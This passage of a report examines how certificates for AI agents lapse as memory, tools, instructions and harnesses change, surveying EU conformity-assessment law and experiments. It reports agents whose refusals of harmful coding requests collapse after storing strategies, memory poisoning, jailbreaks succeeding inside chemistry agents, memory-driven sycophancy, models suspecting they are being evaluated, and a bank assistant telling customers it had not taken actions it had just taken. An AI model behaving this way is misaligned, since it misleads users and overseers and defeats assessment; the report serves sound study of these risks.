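# Certifying AI Systems Whose Behaviour Depends on Memory, Tools and Context

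## What does a certificate cover, and what can change after it is issued?

Certification means checking a product against set requirements and recording the result in a document that buyers, users and authorities can rely on. For most products, such as kettles, a laboratory can test one unit and expect those made later to behave the same way. This is less true of software, because its makers keep patching it, and even less true of AI systems. Many AI systems are now *agents*, which plan and take several steps towards a goal using tools such as search, email or code execution. An agent may store notes about earlier work, read documents that other people edit, and gain new tools while in service. Its behaviour can then change even if nobody has changed the *weights*, the numbers fixed by training that define the underlying model. In this report, *mutable state* means everything outside the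 weights that can change after assessment and affects behaviour.

A certificate describes the system as it was when it was tested. How well it describes the system six months later depends on what the assessors examined and which parts have changed since.

### Conformity assessment

In the European Union, this check is called a *conformity assessment*. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in one section of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists those requirements: a risk management system, governance of the training and testing data, technical documentation, automatic logs,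 information for whoever deploys the system, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these concern documents, processes and design features. Mainly the last concerns behaviour, so a system could come to behave quite differently and still meet most of the requirements.

The *provider*, the party that develops a system and places it on the market, must carry out the assessment. The *deployer*, the party that uses the system professionally, mostly relies on the result. The provider follows one of two routes. In the first, called internal control, it assesses itself in three steps, which are set out in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and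 *post-market monitoring* (the systematic collection of evidence about a product after release) match that documentation. In the second, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for such work, examines the quality system and the documentation.

Under the EU's AI Act, the choice of assessment route depends more on the field of use than on how changeable the system is. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the routes and was written by staff of the German Accreditation Body, which accredits assessors. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical norms that carry a presumption of compliance. Makers of machinery or medical devices follow the procedure in the law that covers their product. For the remaining sensitive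 fields in the Act's Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the only procedure is internal control, in which providers assess themselves. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU system for leaving assessment to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. In employment no such body takes part, although the Commission can change that by a delegated act.

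The two routes produce different documents. A notified body issues a certificate in the strict sense, which is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and can be renewed after a re-assessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. A provider on either route also signs an EU declaration of conformity, which is the main public claim of compliance after a self-assessment. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by signing and must keep the declaration up to date "as appropriate". The declaration has no expiry date. Both documents are claims that a particular system met particular requirements, so this section uses "certificate" for either.

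None of this binds the makers of recruitment software yet. According to the implementation timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges in its recitals that standards and national assessment frameworks both came late. A provider preparing a self-assessment today therefore has a harmonised standard for quality management but none for how accurate or robust its product should be.

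### The model and the system

A certificate of this kind covers an AI system, whereas much of what the public hears about AI safety concerns a model. A model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface, instructions and connections to data. The AI Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) clearly treat agents as systems in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, often with different companies responsible. The model's maker is responsible under one chapter, and the agent's provider is responsible under another if the agent is high-risk.

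In a safety evaluation, a model's developer or an outside group tests what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it helps with dangerous requests. Serban and colleagues list such evaluations among the legal duties of companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The testers choose tasks to learn about the model across many possible products, whereas an assessor of a system checks whether it meets the Act's requirements for its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies and documents. Good scores on a model evaluation therefore do not entitle anyone to sell a recruitment tool in the EU.

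The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish a system's internal objective from its intended purpose. In their example, a company's virtual assistant may have the internal objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with certain tasks. That purpose may require documents of a certain length and format, and questions that stay within the department's field. Whether the assistant fulfils its purpose also depends on the data it uses, the instructions for use and the workflow around it, all of which can change without the model's maker knowing.

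### An invented example: the recruitment agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent that screens job applications. It reads applications from the customer's database, compares each with the job description, ranks the applicants and drafts a reason for each place in the ranking. A recruiter makes the decision. Before the first sale, the company carries out its self-assessment of the agent with one particular model, a short list of tools and an empty memory, and signs the declaration.

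Recruiters then begin to correct the agent. Whenever one moves an applicant up or down and gives a reason, the agent writes itself a note ("for shift supervisors, experience on nights counts for more than a degree"). The next time it ranks applicants, it consults the notes that look relevant. Six months later, the memory holds 4,000 notes. The customer has connected a calendar tool, and the agent now arranges interviews. The provider has also moved the service to a newer model.

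Real products of this type exist. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. They class these agents as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those confined to a narrow procedural task, but an agent that ranks candidates would be unlikely to qualify.

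### What can change

The parts of such an agent change at very different rates, and different people change them. The times below are typical orders of magnitude and vary by product.

| Part | What it holds | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Messages and tool results of the current session | The user, and anyone whose text a tool brings in | Seconds; it usually disappears with the session |
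| Stored memory | Notes, preferences and summaries that outlast a session | The agent, in response to users; administrators | Minutes for a note, months for thousands |
| Retrieved documents | Policies, manuals and web pages that the agent looks up | Whoever controls the source | At any moment, often without notice |
| Tool list and tool descriptions | The tools on offer and the text explaining each | The deployer, who adds tools; the supplier, who can rewrite them | Minutes |
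| System instructions | Standing orders and settings for every session | Provider and deployer | Minutes, for all users at once |
| Permissions | The accounts, data and actions within the agent's reach | Administrators, and users who grant access | One click to grant; sometimes very long to lapse |
| Weights | The model itself | The model's maker; an automatic training process, if the system keeps learning | Weeks or months between releases; hours or less with continual learning |

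Most of the state acts on a language model through the *context window*, the text the model reads before it writes. This includes the **conversation context**, which in the example contains an applicant's CV, so people outside both companies write some of the agent's state every day. If the agent keeps nothing beyond the context, any damage this text does ends with the session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the safety argument that designers can then make, which is that the agent is well behaved if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, because earlier problems do not persist.

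**Stored memory** defeats that argument through several mechanisms that Ding and colleagues describe. A summary from months ago can override new evidence because the search for relevant notes ranks it higher. A skill that the agent learned from one success can run again in a situation it does not fit. Text that an attacker plants in an ordinary session can stay in memory and take effect long after the session ends. Filtering the current prompt fixes none of these problems because their source is already in memory. In the recruitment case, even without an attacker, a single recruiter who strongly dislikes career gaps and corrects the agent every day could in time lead it to mark down applicants with gaps when it works for colleagues who do not share that view.

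Changes to **retrieved documents** often go unnoticed. An agent that consults "the hiring policy" reads whatever the file of that name contains today. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memorix*, a study of coding agents, that a file path therefore does not identify what an agent read. Their experiments show that manuals for the wrong version of a software library can lower an agent's accuracy.

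**System instructions** on file can differ from what the model reads, even though someone at the provider or deployer writes them deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trace how instructions reach the context window of a coding agent. The surrounding program loads the main rule file in full before work starts, but a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only once the agent opens something in that folder. When they changed only the rule file's name, one agent stopped obeying several of the rules because its program looks for a different name. The program that assembles the context is therefore also part of the state, and an update to it can change behaviour even if every instruction stays the same.

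Adding to the **tool list** can affect an agent's behaviour even if it never calls the new tools, because a model typically learns that a tool exists from a short description in its context, and that description can influence it. A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its description, and the deployer then sees nothing new.

**Permissions** work differently because they can change what an agent does without the model reading them. If the agent decides that an applicant is unsuitable and can only draft letters, it leaves a rejection for the recruiter to read. An agent that can also send letters would reject the applicant directly, though the model's text may be identical in both cases. Permissions also tend to remain in place after the reason for granting them has gone. Ding and colleagues mention cached credentials that grant access long after the user meant them to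 expire. They also include other kinds of state, such as ledgers of unfinished tasks, workspaces that several agents share, and triggers that determine when an agent acts unprompted.

The definition of mutable state excludes the **weights**, but they belong in the table because they can change too. In most products built on language models, the weights stay constant between releases and change all at once when the provider adopts a new version. If a system keeps training on data from use, its weights change gradually, with no release date to prompt retesting.

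Undoing a change is harder than making one. The research that Ding and colleagues surveyed concentrates on how agents accumulate and retrieve state, and much less of it covers how to govern or recover that state. They call rollback the rarest capability. To return the recruitment agent to its assessed condition, a provider could empty its memory, but this would delete 4,000 corrections, many of them presumably sound.

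### A notation for what the certificate claims

A few symbols keep these changes apart. Write x for an input, such as a batch of applications for one vacancy; θ for the weights; and s for the state, meaning everything else in the table. Given these, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution

π(y | x; θ, s).

The output includes actions, such as sending an email, as well as text. It is a draw because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so that the same agent may rank the same applicants slightly differently on two runs. After each step an update rule U produces the next state:

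sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ, eₜ),

where e stands for events outside the agent's own work, such as an administrator adding the calendar tool. If the weights keep learning, θ needs an update rule of its own.

This makes the common distinction between locked and adaptive systems precise. A *locked* system's function does not change with use, because its weights are fixed and U does not depend on x or y, at least once a session has ended and its context is gone. An *adaptive* system's function does change with use. The European Commission explains "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system as a self-learning capability that may lead the system to give different results for the same inputs. An AI system may have this capability but need not. Because π is random, different results on two runs are weak evidence of adaptiveness. The distribution of results has to change, and a lasting change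 in it after assessment is called *drift*. The Commission's guidelines do not mention stored memory when they explain adaptiveness. Nannini and colleagues read the term as covering memory accumulation and learning from context, which fits the Commission's description of changed behaviour, though the Court of Justice would have final authority on the interpretation.

A locked system can still be changed. If the provider switched off note-taking, the recruitment agent would be locked in this sense, but an administrator could rewrite its instructions through e.

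The behavioural part of a certificate is then a claim about three things: the weights θ₀ that the assessors tested, a set S of states, and a population P₀ of uses, meaning the tasks and inputs the system will meet. Let ℓ(x, y) be the harm or error in giving output y to input x, for instance the share of suitable applicants whom the agent ranks too low to be interviewed. The certificate claims that

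E[ℓ(x, y)] ≤ ε for every s in S,

where the average E runs over inputs x from P₀ and outputs y from π(y | x; θ₀, s), and ε is the largest acceptable error. Requirements about documentation and oversight do not reduce to a formula like this. Accuracy does, and so do many of the properties that safety evaluations measure. An evaluation of a bare model has the same form, with a state of the testers' choosing, because nobody can run a model without some context, instructions and settings. The states, inputs and uses for which there is evidence make up the *assessed range*.

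Such a claim can lapse in three ways.

*The weights change.* When the provider adopts the newer model, θ₀ becomes θ₁, and every existing test result describes a distribution that the agent no longer uses. The newer model may well be better, but it inherits notes that recruiters wrote to correct the old one. If the old model undervalued night-shift experience and the new one does not, the note about shift supervisors could push the new model too far the other way. Testing the new model with an empty memory would not reveal this problem.

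*The state leaves S.* The assessors tested the recruitment agent with an empty memory, so on a strict reading S contains only that state, and the agent leaves it when it stores its first note. In practice, people read certificates less strictly and assume that a system with a few notes behaves much like a system with none. That is plausible for three notes but much less plausible for 4,000. No one can test every case, because an agent that consults ten notes at a time can select them from 4,000 in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways. Any useful S must therefore rest on an argument about which states resemble those tested, and the provider in the example never made one. The calendar tool also takes the agent outside S, whatever the notes contain.

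*The uses change.* P₀ can become P₁ even if θ and s stay the same, for example when the customer starts hiring nurses with an agent assessed on office jobs, or when applicants start writing their letters with a chatbot. In the example, the calendar tool also changes the uses, because arranging interviews is a different task from ranking people and can go wrong in different ways, such as by offering one group of applicants worse times.

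A lapse in this sense means that the evidence no longer covers the system. It does not show that the system has become unsafe or that the law requires a new assessment, which in the EU depends on the separate test of *substantial modification*. A change to U is even subtler. If the provider decided that the agent should write notes from applicants' complaints as well as recruiters' corrections, the agent would behave the same that day, and only the states it later reached would differ.

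In the recruitment case, the notes, the calendar tool and the model have all changed. If the customer notices after six months that the agent ranks older applicants lower than it used to, any of these changes could be the cause, alone or in combination. To separate their effects, the provider would have to rerun the same applications with the old and the new model, with and without the notes, and with and without the tool. That makes eight versions of the system, each needing many runs because the outputs vary. The provider would also need to know what was in the agent's context when it made the rankings in question. Zhang and colleagues found that current agent memory systems generally assemble this context when it is needed and keep no record of it.

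## How much do memory, tools and context change an AI system's behaviour?

Researchers have run many controlled comparisons of the kind that the recruitment provider would need. They keep the weights fixed, change one part of the state and set the same tasks again. In the notation above, they estimate

Δ(s) = E[ℓ(x, y) | s] − E[ℓ(x, y) | s₀],

the rise in average harm or error when the state moves from s₀, usually an empty memory or a bare model, to s. If Δ(s) were always near zero, evidence gathered at s₀ would hold for every other state. In some experiments it is near zero. In others it is around 40 percentage points, and sometimes it is negative, because the added state makes the system better.

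### Experience that an agent stores for itself

An agent can become less safe by learning from ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor met the benchmark's standard for harmful output in a quarter of cases. Adding an instruction to treat memories as "references" and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%.

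This result comes from one agent with one model and one kind of request. The agent was also tested only with and without the strategies, so it is unclear whether the advice itself caused the damage or whether any long passage about coding would have done the same.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave the models short work histories that contained a tempting shortcut, such as refunds that had earned high ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so in any case. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows how readily models follow a bad precedent but gives little evidence of how often bad precedents arise. The researchers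 also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which a precedent could arise by itself. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each checkpoint used only ten test questions, so the measurements are rough, but a test at round 50 would have given no warning of the collapse.

Observing an agent over time does not isolate the effect of its memory, because the agent's tasks change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company, from the period before it collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. The team therefore froze a copy of the memory every 200 interactions and asked the agent the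 same 40 questions using each copy. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

They tried eight memory designs on real Enron mailboxes and on two invented histories, one of a medical practice and one of a university registrar. Each invented history held about 4,000 interactions, roughly the number of notes the recruitment agent has. On the invented histories, designs that search widely through the whole history reached violation rates of 30% to 50%. A design that keeps only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however long the history grew. In a typical failure, an assistant answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's record. Each stored item may be correct, but a larger store gives the search more chances to return one about the wrong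 person. Most of the rise in violations remained when the history was shuffled.

The team chose questions that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot, so these rates are not estimates of everyday risk. On randomly chosen questions the rate also rose, but from a lower level. The measure counts answers that memory turns from safe to unsafe, without subtracting those it turns from unsafe to safe. The rates therefore give the gross harm from memory, whereas Δ(s) is the net effect.

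Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in agents that keep their memory in plain files on the user's computer. They set 20 programming tasks that could expose passwords and filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations. Leaks became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was smallest with Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate reached 10% (two of the 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six tasks) on the other.

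A larger and more tightly controlled experiment found a much smaller effect. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as assistants in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law, using 156 cases per condition. Adding 80 harmless entries of customer history raised the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 11.1%. The added history changed the result in 13 paired cases, making 11 worse and two better. It was short and did not grow, so it could hardly have produced the accumulation in the office experiments. Huyut also cites work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which agents became safer after a run of harmless tasks, so the direction of the effect is not settled.

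All these histories are honest ones. Someone who deliberately corrupts an agent's memory can steer it into states that ordinary use would rarely reach.

### What a system remembers about its user

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Memory can strengthen this tendency, but the effect depends heavily on what the memory software keeps. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view, then asked the model a question on which that view leads to the wrong answer. They tested five models with three commercial memory products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, using 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on morals. Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's error.

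On the moral questions, this share was 5.7% for GPT-5.2 when the model could read the whole earlier conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. On the science questions, GPT-5.2's share rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

This took very little text. Mem0 supplied about 47 tokens, a sentence or two, for each moral question. Bensal and colleagues blame the step in which the software extracts memories, because it tends to store the user's claims and discard the assistant's objections. When they replaced extraction with a summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate with Mem0's setup fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. It was 6.9% if the user had conceded the error during the conversation. The same mechanism can also help, since models that had first answered a moral question wrongly often switched to the right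 answer when users held correct views. The study's main weakness is that each conversation was about the same question the model was then asked, and the user was wrong by design.

The recruitment agent's notes are one-sided in the same way. They record the recruiter's reason for moving an applicant, but not any objections anyone might have raised.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who asked 90 questions each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from an internet forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They compared how many answers did not even hint at any wrongdoing when the models had no context, the student's own conversations, or a short profile distilled from those conversations.

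| Model | Agreed without context | Change with own conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile changed the answers far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. If so, the wording around a memory matters as much as the memory. They also tested two models on political explanations and found that a student's history brought the answers closer to the student's views only where the model could infer those views. The sample was small and included only students,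 and the researchers built the profiles with a simple method of their own because they couldn't access the memory features of commercial chatbots.

### Facts that have changed

An agent without memory can be safe but useless. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces the MERIT benchmark, which measures both what memory adds and how it goes wrong. Each task runs over several sessions. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in an early session, and the agent has to pay it in a later one. A program then checks whether the agent called the right tool with the right amount. The tasks cover retail support, IT operations and personal assistance, and the main experiments consist of 23,440 sessions.

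Without memory, agents failed every task that depended on an earlier session, because the benchmark is designed so that the fact they need appears only in that session. With memory, success rates on the easiest of these tasks rose by 55 to 100 percentage points. An assessment run with an empty memory would show none of this benefit.

Problems start when a fact is revised, such as when the customer renegotiates the refund. Mishra and Mishra compared ways of storing such facts across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With memories that search for similar text, success rates ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of task. The search returns both the old amount and the new one, without indicating which is current. A memory that rewrites a summary after every session scored 80% to 100%, and a store that overwrites old facts scored 70% to 100%. In a smaller check,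 Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, scored 75% with search and 100% with each of the other two methods.

One search-based system scored 45%, 90% and 75% on the same type of task in three runs that differed only in their random seed. An assessor who ran it once could have reported any of these scores. Retrieving the right fact also did not ensure that the agent used it. In 55 sessions, the text that GPT-4.1 mini received contained the current value, but the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

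Improving the memory software raised success in one case and lowered it in another. When Mishra and Mishra replaced crude truncation with summaries written by a language model, success on revised facts in retail support rose from 0% to 100%. When they replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts with a language model, success on IT tasks that combine several facts fell from 100% to 40%. A provider could make either change as a routine upgrade.

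Lower task success can also reflect caution. Claude Opus 4.8 had full transcripts of the earlier sessions but succeeded in only 75% of the tasks with revised amounts, because it sometimes quoted the new refund correctly and then declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct behaviour, and a bank or shop might well prefer it. The benchmark's users follow scripts, each combination of conditions was tested on ten task sequences, and the memory systems are the researchers' own versions of common designs, so the percentages do not describe any product on the market.

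### Tools and their descriptions

Rewording a tool's description can change which tool an agent picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers edited tools' descriptions without changing their functions. The edits could greatly increase a tool's usage when it competed with alternatives, and assertive wording was among the most effective. The experiments measured which tools the agents picked, not whether they did their work any worse.

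Access to tools can also weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares how models that handle both images and text respond to three sets of harmful requests with and without tools. Every model refused less often with tools on every set, and the rate of failure to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average failure rate without tools, 13.6%, but its rate rose to 18.1% with them. The effect is consistent but modest, and it was measured on harmful requests with images, which are a small part of what most agents handle.

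Some agents write their own tools. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and led the agent to create a tool, while the second was similar but had a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The researchers did not compare these agents with ones that had to start afresh, so the figure doesn't show whether having created a tool earlier changed the risk.

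In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the instructions, tool descriptions and reference material together across three levels of quality. Better tool descriptions were associated with better tool use, and stronger guardrails with more resistance to manipulation. The weakest context could be the cheapest per call and produce the most dangerous behaviour, a concern because deployers may trim instructions to save money. However, Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing tool that scored both the context and the behaviour. The study also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

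### The software around the model

The program that assembles the context, runs the tools and decides when to stop is often called a *harness* or scaffold. Huyut's bank experiment shows its effect on rule-following most clearly, because the rules, cases and models stayed the same while the harness changed. The versions included one with the full bank manual in the model's context, one where the model had to search for the relevant section, and one with a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block actions.

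Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. For qwen3.8-flash-next, it ranged from 82.1% with the searchable manual to 93.6% with the reviewer, moving that model from last place among the four to first. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, Huyut found no detectable difference between harnesses. The test of whether the harness's effect depends on the model fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so this contrast is only suggestive. All four are mid-sized models that a bank could run on its own computers, and stronger ones may behave differently.

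In an easier pilot version of this experiment, every harness scored between 97.3% and 100%, and differences appeared only after Huyut made the cases more realistic. A test that is too easy can therefore make a system look insensitive to its state. Huyut also scored the system's actions, and in 26% of violations the assistant told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. An assessor who read only the conversations would have recorded those cases as correct refusals.

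Safety can change much more than it did in the bank. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares bare models with science agents built on them. Under an automated attack that keeps rephrasing a harmful request, GPT-5.5 alone refused 80% of the time, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. Inside either of two chemistry agents, the model refused 8% of the time or less, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. One of those agents had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, raising refusals from 10% to 40% and reducing successful attacks from 56% to 36%. Each figure comes from a single evaluation of 50 requests, but the 58-point increase in successful attacks on GPT-5.5 is far too large to be noise.

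Such a change can be unintentional. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise the sequence of steps in a coding agent purely for performance. The best-performing version simply generated three solutions and combined them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step tended to select the most detailed solution, which was sometimes the most harmful.

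The evidence on coding ability is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread reflects how well the researchers connected the harnesses to the benchmark. Some differences are also due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, but that is four of 15 tasks, and random variation alone was about half as large.

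Larger comparisons find that the harness matters little on average. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that effects range 5.2 times as widely across models as across harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the harness explains 0.3% of the variance in success and the model explains 2.7%. Even the harness's 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation between harnesses of up to 2.7 percentage points in success rate, because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25 and √(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027. The same calculation gives up to about 8 points for models.

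Averages are also more useful to someone choosing a model, who wants to know what usually matters most, than to an assessor. The assessor has one model in one harness and wants to know whether the results will still hold after that harness is updated. The results in *What Does a Harness Buy?* illustrate that the better harness for one model can be the worse one for another.

### Long conversations and changed instructions

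A model's stated positions can change within a single session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model that was trying to change their positions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%.

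Ordinary reading had less effect. After reading long political texts, six models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to 51 survey questions. After doing their own web research, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. The smallest of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that answers partly at random will sometimes change its answer anyway. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a political position. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its tool choices, so a questionnaire can miss a change in what an agent does.

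A change to a chatbot's instructions affects all its users at once. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. In an apology that month, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Through testing, the company identified the instructions it considered responsible, including directions to reflect the tone of a post and not to be afraid of offending people. This is xAI's own diagnosis, and the company had an interest in clearing its model, but the remedy it announced was to remove the old code, not to retrain the model.

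### Models that suspect a test

The test is also part of the context. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's own tests found that the model voices such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. These findings do not measure how much such suspicions change the model's behaviour. An empty memory might also be a clue that a system is being tested, since few agents in real use have one for long.

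### What one test with an empty memory can establish

Suppose a requirement allows an error rate of 10%. With no history, GPT-5.2 got 5.2% of Bensal and colleagues' moral questions wrong, so it would pass. It would still pass if a memory changed its error rate by only 1.5 points, the effect in Huyut's bank. But with Mem0 and a mistaken user, its error rate was 44.3%. Testing the system with an empty memory would not show which of these effects to expect.

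A better initial score would not have shown how a system would behave once it had accumulated memory. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused almost everything before it stored its strategies, and the models in their 40 cases made no unsafe choices until they had a history. An assessor also cannot lower every score by a fixed amount to account for memory, because the effect varies with the model, the memory design and the task. User profiles hardly changed GPT 5.1's behaviour, but the same kind of profile strongly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

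The largest effects come from experiments designed to find them, using mistaken users, tempting precedents or questions that had already caused problems. These experiments show that behaviour can change greatly while the weights stay fixed, but not how often this happens in deployment. The recruitment agent's self-assessment is good evidence of how it behaves on its first day. Tests with notes in the memory are needed to find out how well the assessment applies once the agent has 4,000 notes, and choosing which notes to test is a separate problem.

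### Simulated and real histories

A provider that wants to test a full memory before the first sale has to invent one, and invented histories only partly resemble real ones. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate 50 invented science conversations, 50 invented moral conversations and 50 real chats. Of the science conversations, 45 seemed at least partly realistic to most raters, close to the 47 for real chats. But only 19 seemed "very realistic" to at least one of four raters, compared with 41 of the moral conversations and 48 of the real chats. These counts are approximate because individual raters often disagreed.

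Whether an artificial history has the same effect on the system as a real one matters more than whether it looks real. Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated, machine-generated ones of equal length. Agreement still rose, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For the first two models, the rises were close to those with real conversations. Part of the effect therefore comes from having a long context of any kind. Filler text can reproduce that part, but it could not have reproduced the 45-point rise that came with profiles of actual people. Llama 4 Scout also produced nonsense with 55% of the artificial contexts, compared with 38% of the real ones.

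In the office experiments of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the real Enron mailboxes led to lower violation rates than the invented histories, but the rates still rose as memory grew, and the memory designs ranked in the same order. This suggests that an invented history can help a provider choose between two memory designs, but the error rate it produces may be very different from the one customers will see. Even the Enron test was a reconstruction, in which an agent read old emails that a person had already dealt with. An agent in real use also shapes its own history, because its rankings influence which corrections the recruiters make and therefore which notes it stores next.

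## When does changed medical software need new approval?

The experiments above measure how much a system's behaviour changes when its state changes. Medical device regulators instead ask whether the manufacturer has changed the product and whether the change is important enough to need another review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first published guidance on this in 1997, and makers of AI devices now use a later version.

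### The American test

Manufacturers bring many kinds of device to the US market by sending the FDA a premarket notification, called a *510(k)* after a section of the law. The FDA clears the device if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) before the manufacturer makes a change to a cleared device that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use.

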